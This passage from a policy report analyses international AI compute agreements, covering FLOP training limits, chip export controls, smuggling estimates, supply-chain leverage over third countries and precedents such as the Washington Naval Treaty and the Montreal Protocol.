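*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that four set numerical limits. Scher and colleagues propose the lowest, 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues) sets a limit of 10^25. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) both set it at 10^27, with licensing from 10^25.

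| Limit | Proposed by | H100s needed for 100 days | Runs of that size that third countries' chips could do at once |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | 290 | 12,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 2,900 | 1,200 |
| 10^27 FLOP | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 290,000 | 12 |

The last column divides third countries' 3.6 million H100-equivalents by the number needed for one run. The result is an upper limit, since many of those chips sit in small clusters or are used for other work. With a lower cap, the parties have to consider more outsiders. At 10^27 FLOP, these are a handful of governments and large companies, but at 10^24 they include anyone with about a million dollars, roughly the cost of such a run.

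Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the number of relevant outsiders will not stay small for long. By Epoch AI's count, the largest data centre in the world had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, and the record doubles every seven months. So in mid-2025 only the largest site could have completed a run of that size in 100 days. A gigawatt-scale site like those planned in France and India would hold about five times as many chips as that run needs.

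For a party that wants to keep its lead, all four limits are too low. The third holder in the example, with 800,000 H100-equivalents, could put half of them into one run and reach 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Multiplying by 2 for efficiency and 1.5 for the margin gives a floor of 4.1 × 10^27. Even if the only outsider were Mistral, using its whole cluster, the floor would be about 3 × 10^26, and only the limits of 10^27 would be high enough.

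A party might still accept a lower limit if it kept its chips. With 2 million H100-equivalents, it could complete a run of 4.1 × 10^27 FLOP within about 60 days of deciding to break the limit. A low cap on its chip stock would remove that option.

### The case for a very low limit, and the trouble with it

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends the institute's limit of 10^24 FLOP mainly on the grounds that nobody knows how much training compute would produce an AI able to automate AI research, let alone a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at every mental task). The best-known method for predicting a model's performance from its compute assumes that algorithms and data stay the same, but both are improving quickly. MIRI compares this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible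 to brake hard.

MIRI also expected any agreement to take a year or two to come into effect. According to the older estimate it cites, the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, so by then a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be as good as one that had previously needed 3 to 9 times as much. MIRI thinks current models may already be close to some dangerous abilities.

Under the proposal, people could keep using models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP before the agreement, and could train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP. Other exceptions could cover uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Even so, MIRI accepts that setting the limit too low would sacrifice a great deal of value.

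The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticises that number for staying fixed while the compute used in frontier training doubles about every six months, and cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26. Raising the threshold makes sense for a regulator that wants paperwork only from the most advanced developers, because ordinary models keep getting bigger. But a treaty that aims to keep a dangerous ability out of reach has to lower its threshold over time, because achieving that ability takes less and less compute.

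The strongest practical objection to a limit of 10^24 is that inspectors could not find violators. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly because of its large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 has air-cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. At 40% efficiency, a site with 10,000 could perform a 10^24 run in three days and a 10^25 run in a month, so an outsider could break either limit with a cluster too small to see from above. But a 100-day run of 10^27 would need 29 times as many chips as the smallest site satellites can reliably spot.

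The figure of 10,000 rests on a single study of openly available images, and intelligence agencies may do better. But an owner who tries to hide a site may be able to conceal more than 10,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate that about a million of the world's 20 million chips might still have no known owner after careful tracing of sales. That is 5%, slightly more than the largest third holder has in the example.

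MIRI partly concedes this, saying that inspectors probably couldn't reliably enforce the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters. It argues that 16 chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, assuming a fast, low-precision form of arithmetic, and that someone might notice in that time. At the slower speed used in the table, they would need about five years. A run of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size used in earlier examples, would take the same cluster almost 700 years even on MIRI's faster assumption, so the limit is very strict if training runs become dangerous only near today's frontier. But if better algorithms have made 10^22 FLOP enough to train a dangerous model, the limit is lenient, because 16 H100s could do that in about a week.

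### What the margin protects

The analysis so far assumes that a party wants to stay ahead of the third holder. That is a reasonable aim for a government that fears military or economic domination, and the formula suits such a government, which needs more compute if the third holder has more. But more compute would not stop the third holder from building a dangerous AI system. A government that mainly fears that outcome has to persuade the third holder to accept the limit or keep it from getting the chips.

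In Gan's model, the leading country can slow down a great deal and still keep its lead, but doing so hardly reduces the danger. At full speed, it puts half its compute into making AI more capable. To stay ahead of the follower, it needs to put in only about 0.85%, because most of the follower's progress comes from copying and there is less to copy as it gets closer. That is a share of a growing stock, so a fixed cap could not necessarily be as low. Moving at this minimum speed leaves a 72% chance of catastrophe in the model, compared with 80% if both countries race.

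A somewhat faster pace is safer in the model because it shortens the time during which the follower is developing dangerous systems. If spending on safety research stays at its usual level, the best constant share is 2.5%. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 57%, and 33 of those 57 percentage points come from the follower. These probabilities start from a scenario in which unrestrained development is extremely dangerous, so the levels are relevant only to people who accept that scenario. The split between leader and follower is more informative, since it shows that even though the leader can slow its work and improve its safety, more than half of the remaining risk comes from a programme it doesn't control.

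The best argument for a margin as protection against danger is that whoever builds very advanced AI first could use it to stop or contain everyone else's. Gan's results depend heavily on this assumption. After both countries pause for 24 months while safety research continues, Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 7% if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, and at 79% if the slower country carries on regardless. So a government that wants a large margin for safety has to explain what it would do with its lead. A plan to defend against other people's AI supports a higher stock cap, not larger training runs. If the government plans to force others to stop, it should explain why it would wait until it had a more advanced AI to do so.

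A higher cap can even help the outsider. The follower in Gan's model initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's work. If third holders depend on the United States and China to a similar degree, every increase in the cap gives them better models and ideas to copy, including those needed to build something dangerous.

In negotiations, it will be hard to tell whether a government wants to prevent dangerous systems or keep a lead, since one that wants a lead has every reason to talk about safety. One way to find out is to ask what cap it would accept if the third holder joined the agreement and let inspectors in. A government worried about dangerous systems should then accept a lower cap, because inspectors could check that nobody was training such a system. A government that wants a lead would still insist on having 1.5 times as much compute as the third holder, so it would accept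 a lower cap only if the third holder gave up chips.

MIRI draws a similar distinction between preventing superintelligence and stopping AI from advancing at all. Someone who worries about job losses might want the limit low enough that nobody trains a better model than today's. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, which would probably take more compute to train than today's best models did. It recommends a limit below the frontier only because nobody knows how much more.

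A government that wants to prevent dangerous systems therefore has reason to bring outsiders into the agreement, and how wide the agreement has to be depends on the limit. If systems become dangerous at 10^27 FLOP, the parties might need to win over about a dozen governments and companies, most of them easy to identify. If systems become dangerous at 10^24 FLOP, the parties would need nearly every country to join and would have to police thousands of owners at home.

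## Use chip supply to hold third holders down

Governments that worry about a third holder's compute can try to stop it buying chips. Soviet negotiators could not limit the British and French arsenals this way, because Britain and France did not need Moscow's consent to keep them and Washington wanted to keep supplying Britain's missiles. Most third holders of compute depend on suppliers in several countries, and some of those suppliers would be very hard to replace. If the United States and China restricted sales together, compute elsewhere would grow more slowly, and so would the floor it sets on US–China reductions.

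### Who can refuse whom

American companies design most of the world's AI chips. Factories in Taiwan make them with Dutch, Japanese and American machines, and add high-bandwidth memory, a fast type that AI chips need in large amounts. Most of that memory comes from South Korea.

| Link in the chain | Main suppliers | Whom they can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States | Anyone who wants to buy AI chips |
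| Manufacture | Taiwan | Chip designers |
| Chipmaking machines | Netherlands, Japan, United States | Factories that need machines, parts or repairs |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Chip designers and manufacturers |
| Raw materials | China | Manufacturers in all the other countries |

The United States can restrict chip sales more widely than any other country. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, so it can forbid a sale from Taiwan to Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this authority still covers advanced chips bound for any country. A supply limit would have to cover companies besides Nvidia. Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in those chips in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's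 count.

American allies have been selective in restricting China's chipmaking. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) explains that export controls have cut China off from extreme ultraviolet lithography, the standard process for making the most advanced chips. Japan and the Netherlands also restricted spare parts and upgrades for older machines. But they would not stop their companies from servicing machines already in Chinese factories, arguing that Chinese engineers would quickly take over the work.

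These allies could become third holders themselves, and Washington needs their help to restrict everyone else. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warns that if the United States limited chip sales to close allies, Japan and the Netherlands might refuse to tighten their controls on China, or even lift existing ones. A supply limit is therefore a much stronger tool against the UAE or India than against South Korea, which makes memory for AI chips.

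*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the United States and its partners as dominant in semiconductors and China as dominant in critical raw materials. China could use those materials to help enforce a joint limit, or to punish the United States for imposing one alone.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration designed a system of caps for third countries in January 2025, a week before it left office. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but exempted favoured buyers. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* says the rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The main aim was to preserve the American lead over China, but a joint US–China limit could use the same design.

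The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies and chip-industry partners, including France, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy AI chips without limit. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy none. About 120 countries in the middle tier, among them India, Switzerland and the UAE, each got a quota for 2025–27. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* puts the quota at 49,901 H100-equivalents, worth about $1.25 billion. Several kinds of buyer could exceed the quota.

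| Buyer or owner | Limit in a middle-tier country |
|---|---|
| The country as a whole | About 50,000 H100-equivalents, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with Washington |
| A small buyer | About 1,700 a year without a licence, outside the quota |
| An approved company from the middle tier | 320,000 by the end of 2027 |
| An approved company from the United States or another top-tier country | 7% of its worldwide AI compute in any one country, and 25% in the whole tier |

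Under the last exemption, Google, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, could have put 350,000 of them in a single middle-tier country, seven times the quota. The rule would therefore have limited local owners while leaving room for American cloud companies. A treaty that counts chips by owner would count those companies' chips under the American cap anyway.

In the worked example, a third holder with 800,000 H100-equivalents produced a floor of 6 points, or 6% of the world's compute. A quota of 50,000 would have lowered that floor to about 0.4 points, with everything else unchanged. But France, Japan and South Korea were not subject to a quota, so a party that feared one of them would have gained nothing.

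The rule also did little to limit the total. A quota of 50,000 H100-equivalents for each of 120 countries comes to 6 million, more than the 3.6 million that all third countries had at the end of 2025. The rule would not have enforced a strict limit on training runs either. In about two months at 40% efficiency, 50,000 H100-equivalents can perform 10^26 FLOP, 100 times the limit in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues.

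Countries in the middle tier objected strongly. India and Israel complained about being excluded from the top group, and Poland and the Baltic states were also in the middle tier, despite being NATO members. Ten EU countries were exempt and 17 had quotas. Hmaidi and Chang, in *US swings boldly to block China's AI progress*, point out that a cloud company serving Austria would have had a reason to build in Germany, although the EU is supposed to be a single market.

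Malaysia had the most to lose. CSIS cites projections that its data centres would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, with nearly half of that capacity suited to the newest Nvidia chips. At 1.5 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, that portion could hold about 2.5 million, or 50 times the quota. CSIS expected even countries with no realistic hope of leading in AI to resent being forbidden to try.

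The caps never took effect because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies would have had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026. The episode is good evidence of political opposition to such caps from both American companies and friendly governments, but it provides no evidence about whether the caps would have worked.

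### The rules in force

Current American rules are meant to keep advanced chips away from China. They do not cap any third country's stock, so a company in France can buy as many chips as it can afford.

Washington loosened its export rules for China itself in January 2026. The Commerce Department now considers sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200, a generation behind the best, case by case. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the exporter must show that the computing power going to China is no more than half of what American customers receive. The export rules therefore already include a ratio between the two countries, though it applies to new shipments, not total stocks. The Federal Register text also requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves.

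Chinese companies outside China also face limits. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* describes May 2026 guidance confirming that exporters need a licence to supply any company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever it operates. The guidance still left Chinese companies free to rent chips owned by others.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of that gap. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule aims to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, counted across linked sites. Data centres already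 above it have 90 days to get a licence.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on to China. American companies building in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Washington could turn these licences into quotas with little new law, since it would only have to decide how many to grant. Extending them to Europe and Japan would be much harder politically.

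### What a joint limit would need from China

Hmaidi and Chang argue that other countries have no choice but to follow American rules until China or someone else can supply high-end chips. A limit on third holders that only Washington enforced would therefore last only until then. For it to last longer, China would have to restrict its own chip exports, chiefly those of Huawei, its leading AI chipmaker.

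The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei is exploring foreign markets such as Malaysia and Egypt and will start selling its next chip, the Ascend 960, in 2027. Huawei does not yet have many chips to export. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. Huawei's output would be roughly 140,000 to 360,000 H100-equivalents, enough to fill between three and seven of the Diffusion Rule's national quotas if it exported every chip.

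CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* deliberately assumes much higher production, with Huawei making 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's total computing power falls from 5% of Nvidia's to 4% and then 2%, because Nvidia is growing faster. That comparison is useful for judging the race between the two countries, but misleading for a supply limit. If Nvidia could no longer sell to third holders, the limit's effect would depend on how many chips Huawei made, which rises fivefold in CFR's scenario. Even if each chip were worth only a third of an H100, 4 million would add 1.3 million H100-equivalents a year.

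A shortage of high-bandwidth memory may keep Huawei well below that. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese memory maker was producing this memory in volume by late November. Huawei was shipping its own but had not named the source. An inspector trying to forecast Chinese chip exports would need to know where that memory came from.

Beijing would lose little by giving up exports for now, because Chinese developers want more chips than Huawei can make. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, describes domestic suppliers taking over as Nvidia retreats. But if a stock cap were set at 10 points, about what China already has, Huawei could sell new chips at home only to replace old ones. It would then have far more reason to export, as would American chipmakers after losing most of their domestic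 sales.

The two governments would also have to agree on a quota for each third country and exchange sales records, so that a buyer could not fill its quota twice, once from Nvidia and once from Huawei. Both would have to treat chips leaving their own data centres as exports. At a cap of 10 points, the United States would have 62 points of surplus chips, or 12.4 million H100-equivalents. If 5% of those went missing, third holders could gain 620,000.

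### Threatening to throttle China

Washington could also use its control of chips to bring China into an agreement. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that Beijing will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle China to secure a deal that slows both countries. Restricting China's access to chips and chipmaking machines is the obvious way to carry out that threat.

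The plan conflicts with Amodei's, which combines coordination with China and firm export controls. Threatening restrictions helps in bargaining only if Beijing believes Washington would drop them once China agreed to slow down. If American officials see the controls as permanent, they have nothing to offer in return.

The strength of the threat depends on how fast China's own chip production grows. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, under two American policies. If Chinese production grows slowly, the American lead in 2030 would be 17 to 1 with strict controls and 5 to 1 with a looser, deal-making approach. If it grows quickly, the lead would be 5 to 1 with strict controls and 3 to 1 with the looser approach. Carrying out the threat would therefore hurt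 China badly in the first case and much less in the second, which is a reason for Washington to use the threat early if it uses it at all.

China can make threats too. In 2025 the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls, and reversed the decision within months. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* interprets the reversal as an implicit admission that Chinese pressure works, including through licences for raw materials. Rhodium's December analysis predicts that fear of retaliation will help keep Washington from committing fully to either policy.

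A failed threat would also make third holders harder to restrain, because China would still have Huawei's chips to sell and would have one less reason to withhold them from countries that the United States had refused to supply.

### Chips already sold, smuggled or stockpiled

A supply limit does not reduce the number of chips that third countries already have. Those chips would normally soon matter less, because sales of new ones are growing so fast. But if the United States and China stopped adding chips, old chips elsewhere would stay as important relative to the US and Chinese stocks for as long as they worked. American companies could switch off the chips they own in third countries, but not those that belong to Mistral.

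Third holders would also have time to stockpile chips. Six months before Washington restricted memory exports in December 2024, Western media reported that it might do so, and Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen say this gave Huawei ample time to build a stockpile. Negotiations between the United States and China would probably give longer notice. To prevent a rush to buy, the two governments would have to restrict sales before they knew whether they would reach an agreement.

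Smuggling is the best-documented weakness. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch used two methods. In the first, it counted nearly 300,000 chips reported missing or diverted in indictments and the news. It then allowed for false allegations and assumed that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which gave a median of 530,000. In the second, it estimated how many sellers were active in China's grey market and how much each sold, which gave 700,000.

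Neither method is precise. The detection rate is a guess based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two companies, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for a large share of the recorded cases, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. An earlier estimate from the newsletter ChinaTalk, 452,000, is roughly similar, but both estimates draw on the same work by the Center for a New American Security, so neither independently confirms the other.

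Even the low end of the range is almost six times a Diffusion Rule quota. If a third holder could smuggle in 660,000 H100-equivalents, the floor in the worked example would be about 5 points, close to what it was without a supply limit. Few countries could match China's demand or its network of brokers, so this is a pessimistic case. But under a joint limit, the same brokers could send chips out of China. Reselling restricted chips is legal inside China, according to Epoch, and Beijing would have to police a market it has so far tolerated.

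Tighter rules in one place tend to move smuggling elsewhere. Washington restricted sales to Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. The Carnegie Endowment predicted in May 2025 that the next round of controls would push it to India, other parts of Asia or Latin America. Eighteen months later, Brazil was on the list of countries that need licences. A worldwide limit would leave smugglers fewer places to go, which is one advantage of the Diffusion Rule's design. But a buyer could have exploited the rule's exemption for small buyers by setting up several shell companies and claiming 1,700 chips for each.

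### Pressure to sell

Refused sales cost chipmakers a lot of money. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* cites reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s. Those chips would have about as much computing power as China's entire stock at the end of 2025.

Opponents of export controls also make a public-interest case. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that losing the Chinese market would weaken American chipmakers and their ability to innovate, so controls should be as few as possible. Chipmakers would lose much more than the Chinese market under a joint limit, which would also restrict their sales at home and in third countries.

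Industry may influence enforcement as well as rules. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, the department's export-control bureau. Commerce added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies on 23 November 2026, after months of delay.

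The American government also runs a programme to promote exports of AI technology. Winter-Levy and Tawil's *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) argues that the government should use it for strategic ends instead of approving deals that companies would make anyway. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* argues more broadly that the administration makes technology policy deal by deal, without a coherent strategy. A supply limit would need a consistent policy, because a single generous deal could undo it. The planned campus in Abu Dhabi, for example, would hold 7.5 million H100-equivalents, more than the 120 national quotas combined.

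### New chipmakers and the reaction to denial

China's experience suggests how a determined country might get around a supply limit. Chinese factories lack extreme ultraviolet machines, so they use older equipment and print each layer of a chip in several passes. This works, but it is slower and produces more defects. *Silent Saboteurs* cites a report that SMIC, China's main manufacturer of advanced chips, raised the share of its Huawei AI chips that were usable from 20% to 40% in about a year.

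China is also developing its own lithography machines. In *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, Chiu (2026) says these machines are not ready for production, but that American and allied companies are speeding up their development by continuing to service foreign machines in China.

Few third holders could build their own AI chip industry as China has. A new chipmaker in India or the Gulf would need Dutch machines and Korean memory, and the suppliers could refuse to sell them. South Korea is the main exception, because it makes the memory and Samsung has long made advanced processors. If its government felt mistreated, South Korea could probably supply itself sooner than any other third holder, though Samsung's factories also rely on American and Dutch equipment.

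Countries can escape American control without making their own chips. CSIS warned that middle-tier countries might together develop a modest set of AI technologies that would give them some independence, and that the Diffusion Rule gave them a reason to favour open-weight models. According to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, an export-control order forced it to shut the model off for all users. The report says the shutdown angered companies and middle powers, and made models that nobody can withdraw more attractive.

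It is harder to say how much denying countries chips speeds up their efforts to make their own. China wanted its own chip industry anyway, and after four years of controls Huawei still makes only a few per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia. This suggests a supply limit could keep most third holders' compute low into the 2030s if China took part. If China sold chips to them instead, the limit would weaken as fast as Huawei's output grew.

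## Bring third holders in, or write terms for their growth

Countries that the United States and China refuse to supply with chips have a strong reason to look for another supplier. The two governments could instead invite those countries into the agreement, or leave them out and let the US and Chinese limits rise if those countries' compute grows. Naval negotiators tried both approaches between the world wars.

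### Four kinds of membership

In the worked example, the United States and China were each capped at 10% of the world's compute, and the largest outsider had 4%. The formula's other two terms cancelled out, so the floor was the margin of 1.5 times the outsider's stock, or 6% of the world's compute.

| Membership | What the outsider must do | Floor it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral cap, others join later | Nothing at first | 6 points, rising as it buys chips |
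| Freeze while the two cut | Buy chips only to replace old ones | 4 points |
| Fixed ratios | Stay below a set fraction of the parties' cap | None, if the fraction is two-thirds or less |
| One rule for all | Obey the same limit as the parties | No cap is low enough or high enough for a party that insists on a lead |

A bilateral cap is the quickest to negotiate, but it lets outsiders determine the floor until they join. A freeze on outsiders' compute is more stable. The margin of 1.5 covers what an outsider could add during the four months a party needs to rebuild, so if the freeze is reliable, the party can drop the margin and the floor falls to 4 points. Gorbachev asked Britain and France for a nuclear freeze in 1986, and Pifer and Tyson proposed one thirty years later.

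With fixed ratios, the outsider's limit shrinks whenever the parties' limit does. If the outsider's limit is two-thirds of the parties' cap, the floor is 1.5 times that, which equals the cap however low the cap goes. Ratios do not solve the offset problem, though. China would notice that three American allies, each with a fifth of the American limit, would together add 60% to the American side.

A single rule for all countries could limit chip stocks or training runs. If every country has the same limit on its stock, no party can be sure of a lead over a country rich enough to reach that limit. A common limit on training runs is easier for the leading countries to accept, because they keep their extra chips and the models they have already trained.

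### Ratios: the Washington treaty of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty set limits for the five largest navies left after the First World War. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of battleships. Japan could have 315,000 tons, or 60% as much, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. These limits were well below what some navies had or were building, so the signatories had to scrap dozens of large ships. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty as a precedent for limits that require such cuts.

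In return for Japan's lower limit, the United States and Britain promised not to build new bases or fortifications across much of the western Pacific. With no strong enemy bases nearby, Japan could defend its home waters with a smaller fleet.

The battleship limits lasted about 14 years, but the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in those instead. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* allowed Japan about 70% of the American tonnage across these classes, and the same submarine tonnage as the United States. France and Italy stayed out of this part of the treaty because Italy wanted equality with France and France refused.

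Japan's government eventually decided it could not accept a permanently lower rank. In December 1934 it gave two years' notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty, and under the treaty's terms one country's notice ended the limits for everyone. The powers met in London to negotiate a replacement, but Japan walked out when the others refused it equality. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation, reported in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936) that only Britain and the United States had been willing to keep the ratios.

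Resentment of the ratio was only part of the cause. Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931, and officers who had always opposed the treaty were gaining power. Still, the limits ended because a member wanted a higher ratio, not because an outsider had grown. A compute treaty that set ratios would face the same danger from any member that expected to grow.

### One rule and a price for staying out: the Montreal Protocol of 1987

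The Montreal Protocol covers chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members first agreed to cut these chemicals and later to phase them out. Developing countries that used little of them could wait ten years before starting their cuts.

Countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions. Members stopped importing the chemicals from them in 1990 and stopped exporting the chemicals to them in 1993. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it obeyed the limits. In 1990 the members also set up a fund, which richer countries pay into, to help developing countries switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every member of the United Nations has now joined.

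The trade limits and the fund were introduced so close together that it is hard to tell which had more effect. China and India had both held out for money, which suggests that trade limits alone were not enough to persuade large countries that could make the chemicals themselves.

A compute treaty could threaten non-members with a heavier loss than the protocol could, because far fewer countries can make advanced AI chips than could make refrigerants. But it would face two difficulties that the protocol did not. Chemical companies developed substitutes, so countries could give up the old chemicals and still have refrigerators, whereas a country forbidden to train a large model has no equivalent substitute. The protocol also moved every member towards zero use of the chemicals, so no country had to accept a lower rank than its neighbour. A common limit on training runs is closer to that approach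 than a ratio of chips is.

### How current AI proposals treat outsiders

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues combines a common rule with a much harsher penalty for staying out. The United States and China start by exchanging information about their data centres and giving notice of large training runs. Other countries voluntarily disclose information in the same format. The aim is for nearly every country to have joined by the time the limits apply.

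Only members could own or operate AI chips in significant numbers, and they would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to anyone else. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries, although Scher and colleagues suggest members could end that too. If a country, inside or outside the treaty, seemed about to build a superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort military strikes on its chips.

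Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but Beijing would not accept it as a signatory, so the draft has a special arrangement for it. Taiwan never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in its present status, yet it lets international inspectors into its nuclear sites under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues propose a similar agreement for chips.

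Smaller members would have little say. The United States and China would at first be the only members of the executive council, each with a veto. The council could invite others to its discussions and might later admit some of them. Only the council could amend the treaty. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP, anywhere in the world, would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. In exchange, the council's members would pay the running costs.

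Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to bring in most of the reluctant countries. That is plausible for a country that buys all its chips, but less certain for South Korea or Japan, whose companies supply things the chip industry cannot easily do without.

Finke considers a different membership, in which the NATO countries and China sign and some weaker states stay out. Finke thinks it more likely that every country able to host frontier AI would sign, but uses the smaller group to check that the agreement could survive without the rest. France, Germany and Britain would be members, but Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India and the UAE do not belong to NATO, so most of the chip supply chain and some of the most ambitious buyers would be outside the treaty. The treaty would need separate supply agreements with several of these countries.

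Finke also assumes that no signatory can remotely shut down another's chips, which leaves reputation as the main reason to comply. Outsiders' behaviour then matters more, because a government that sees an outsider catching up has a respectable excuse for leaving.

### Why a country with little compute might refuse

Most middle powers have no realistic chance of leading in AI, and they would suffer along with everyone else if a careless developer caused a catastrophe. So they have good reasons to want a US–China agreement, but fewer to want one that locks in their own position.

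The simplest objection is that today's holdings are a poor guide to what a country will need. A freeze signed now would stop India before it had filled the gigawatt site planned at Visakhapatnam, and would leave the UAE with an almost empty campus. A ratio based on present stocks would have the same effect more slowly. Japan already had a large navy when it accepted a lower limit than Britain and the United States in 1922, whereas many countries would be accepting a low rank in a technology they had barely begun to use.

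A common limit on training runs avoids ranking countries by their chips, but it favours those that have already trained strong models. The draft treaty lets people keep using models that predate the agreement. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 such models above the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, as of mid-2025. Their owners are mostly American and Chinese. Some owners published the weights, so other countries could use those models too. But without an exemption, nobody could train a successor suited to their own language or industry.

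Governments also worry about depending on others. Countries that remember how an American order shut off Claude Fable 5 will not give up their own chips for a promise of access that Washington could withdraw in a day.

Several offers might make membership worth having:

- A guaranteed supply of compute for running models, inside the country's own borders, which neither Washington nor Beijing could cut off alone.
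- A path to a higher limit as the country's economy and population grow, with reviews on fixed dates.
- Seats on the body that counts chips and judges whether an outsider has grown too large.
- Money for countries that cancel data centres they have started, along the lines of the Montreal fund.
- A promise that the two large powers will cut first, which is what Britain and France asked for in the 1980s.

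The first offer conflicts with the aim of keeping third holders' compute small, unless the new chips are of little use for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one way to limit their use for training. Engineers would group the chips in sets of, say, 128, with fast links inside each set and very slow ones to the outside. A set could send and receive text, so it could run a model for thousands of users, but it could not exchange the much larger amounts of data that training across many sets requires. Inspectors would need physical access to check that nobody had added faster cables.

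In the formula, such chips would add to the third holder's total stock but barely to the share it could put into one training run. Under a cap of 10 points, the United States would have 62 points of surplus chips, so it could be generous with them. The method doesn't address the fear that a careless owner will run large numbers of AI agents, because these chips would be meant for running models.

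Smaller countries also have some bargaining power as hosts. Scher and colleagues mention the possibility of moving important data centres to third countries, which could seize the chips if a party left the agreement. Neither the United States nor China would like that, but it would give the host a real part in enforcement. Because the host would hold chips that both parties feared losing, it might charge for the service.

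### Clauses that let limits rise: London, 1930 and 1936

If some countries stay out, the parties can write the treaty so that their own limits rise when an outsider's compute grows. The naval powers called this an escalator clause.

The 1930 London Naval Treaty needed terms for outsiders' growth because France and Italy were free to build cruisers, destroyers and submarines, which the United States, Britain and Japan had agreed to limit. Under Article 21, if a party believed that an outsider's new ships "materially affected" its security, it could announce how many extra tons it needed and why, and then build them. The other parties could then add tonnage in proportion.

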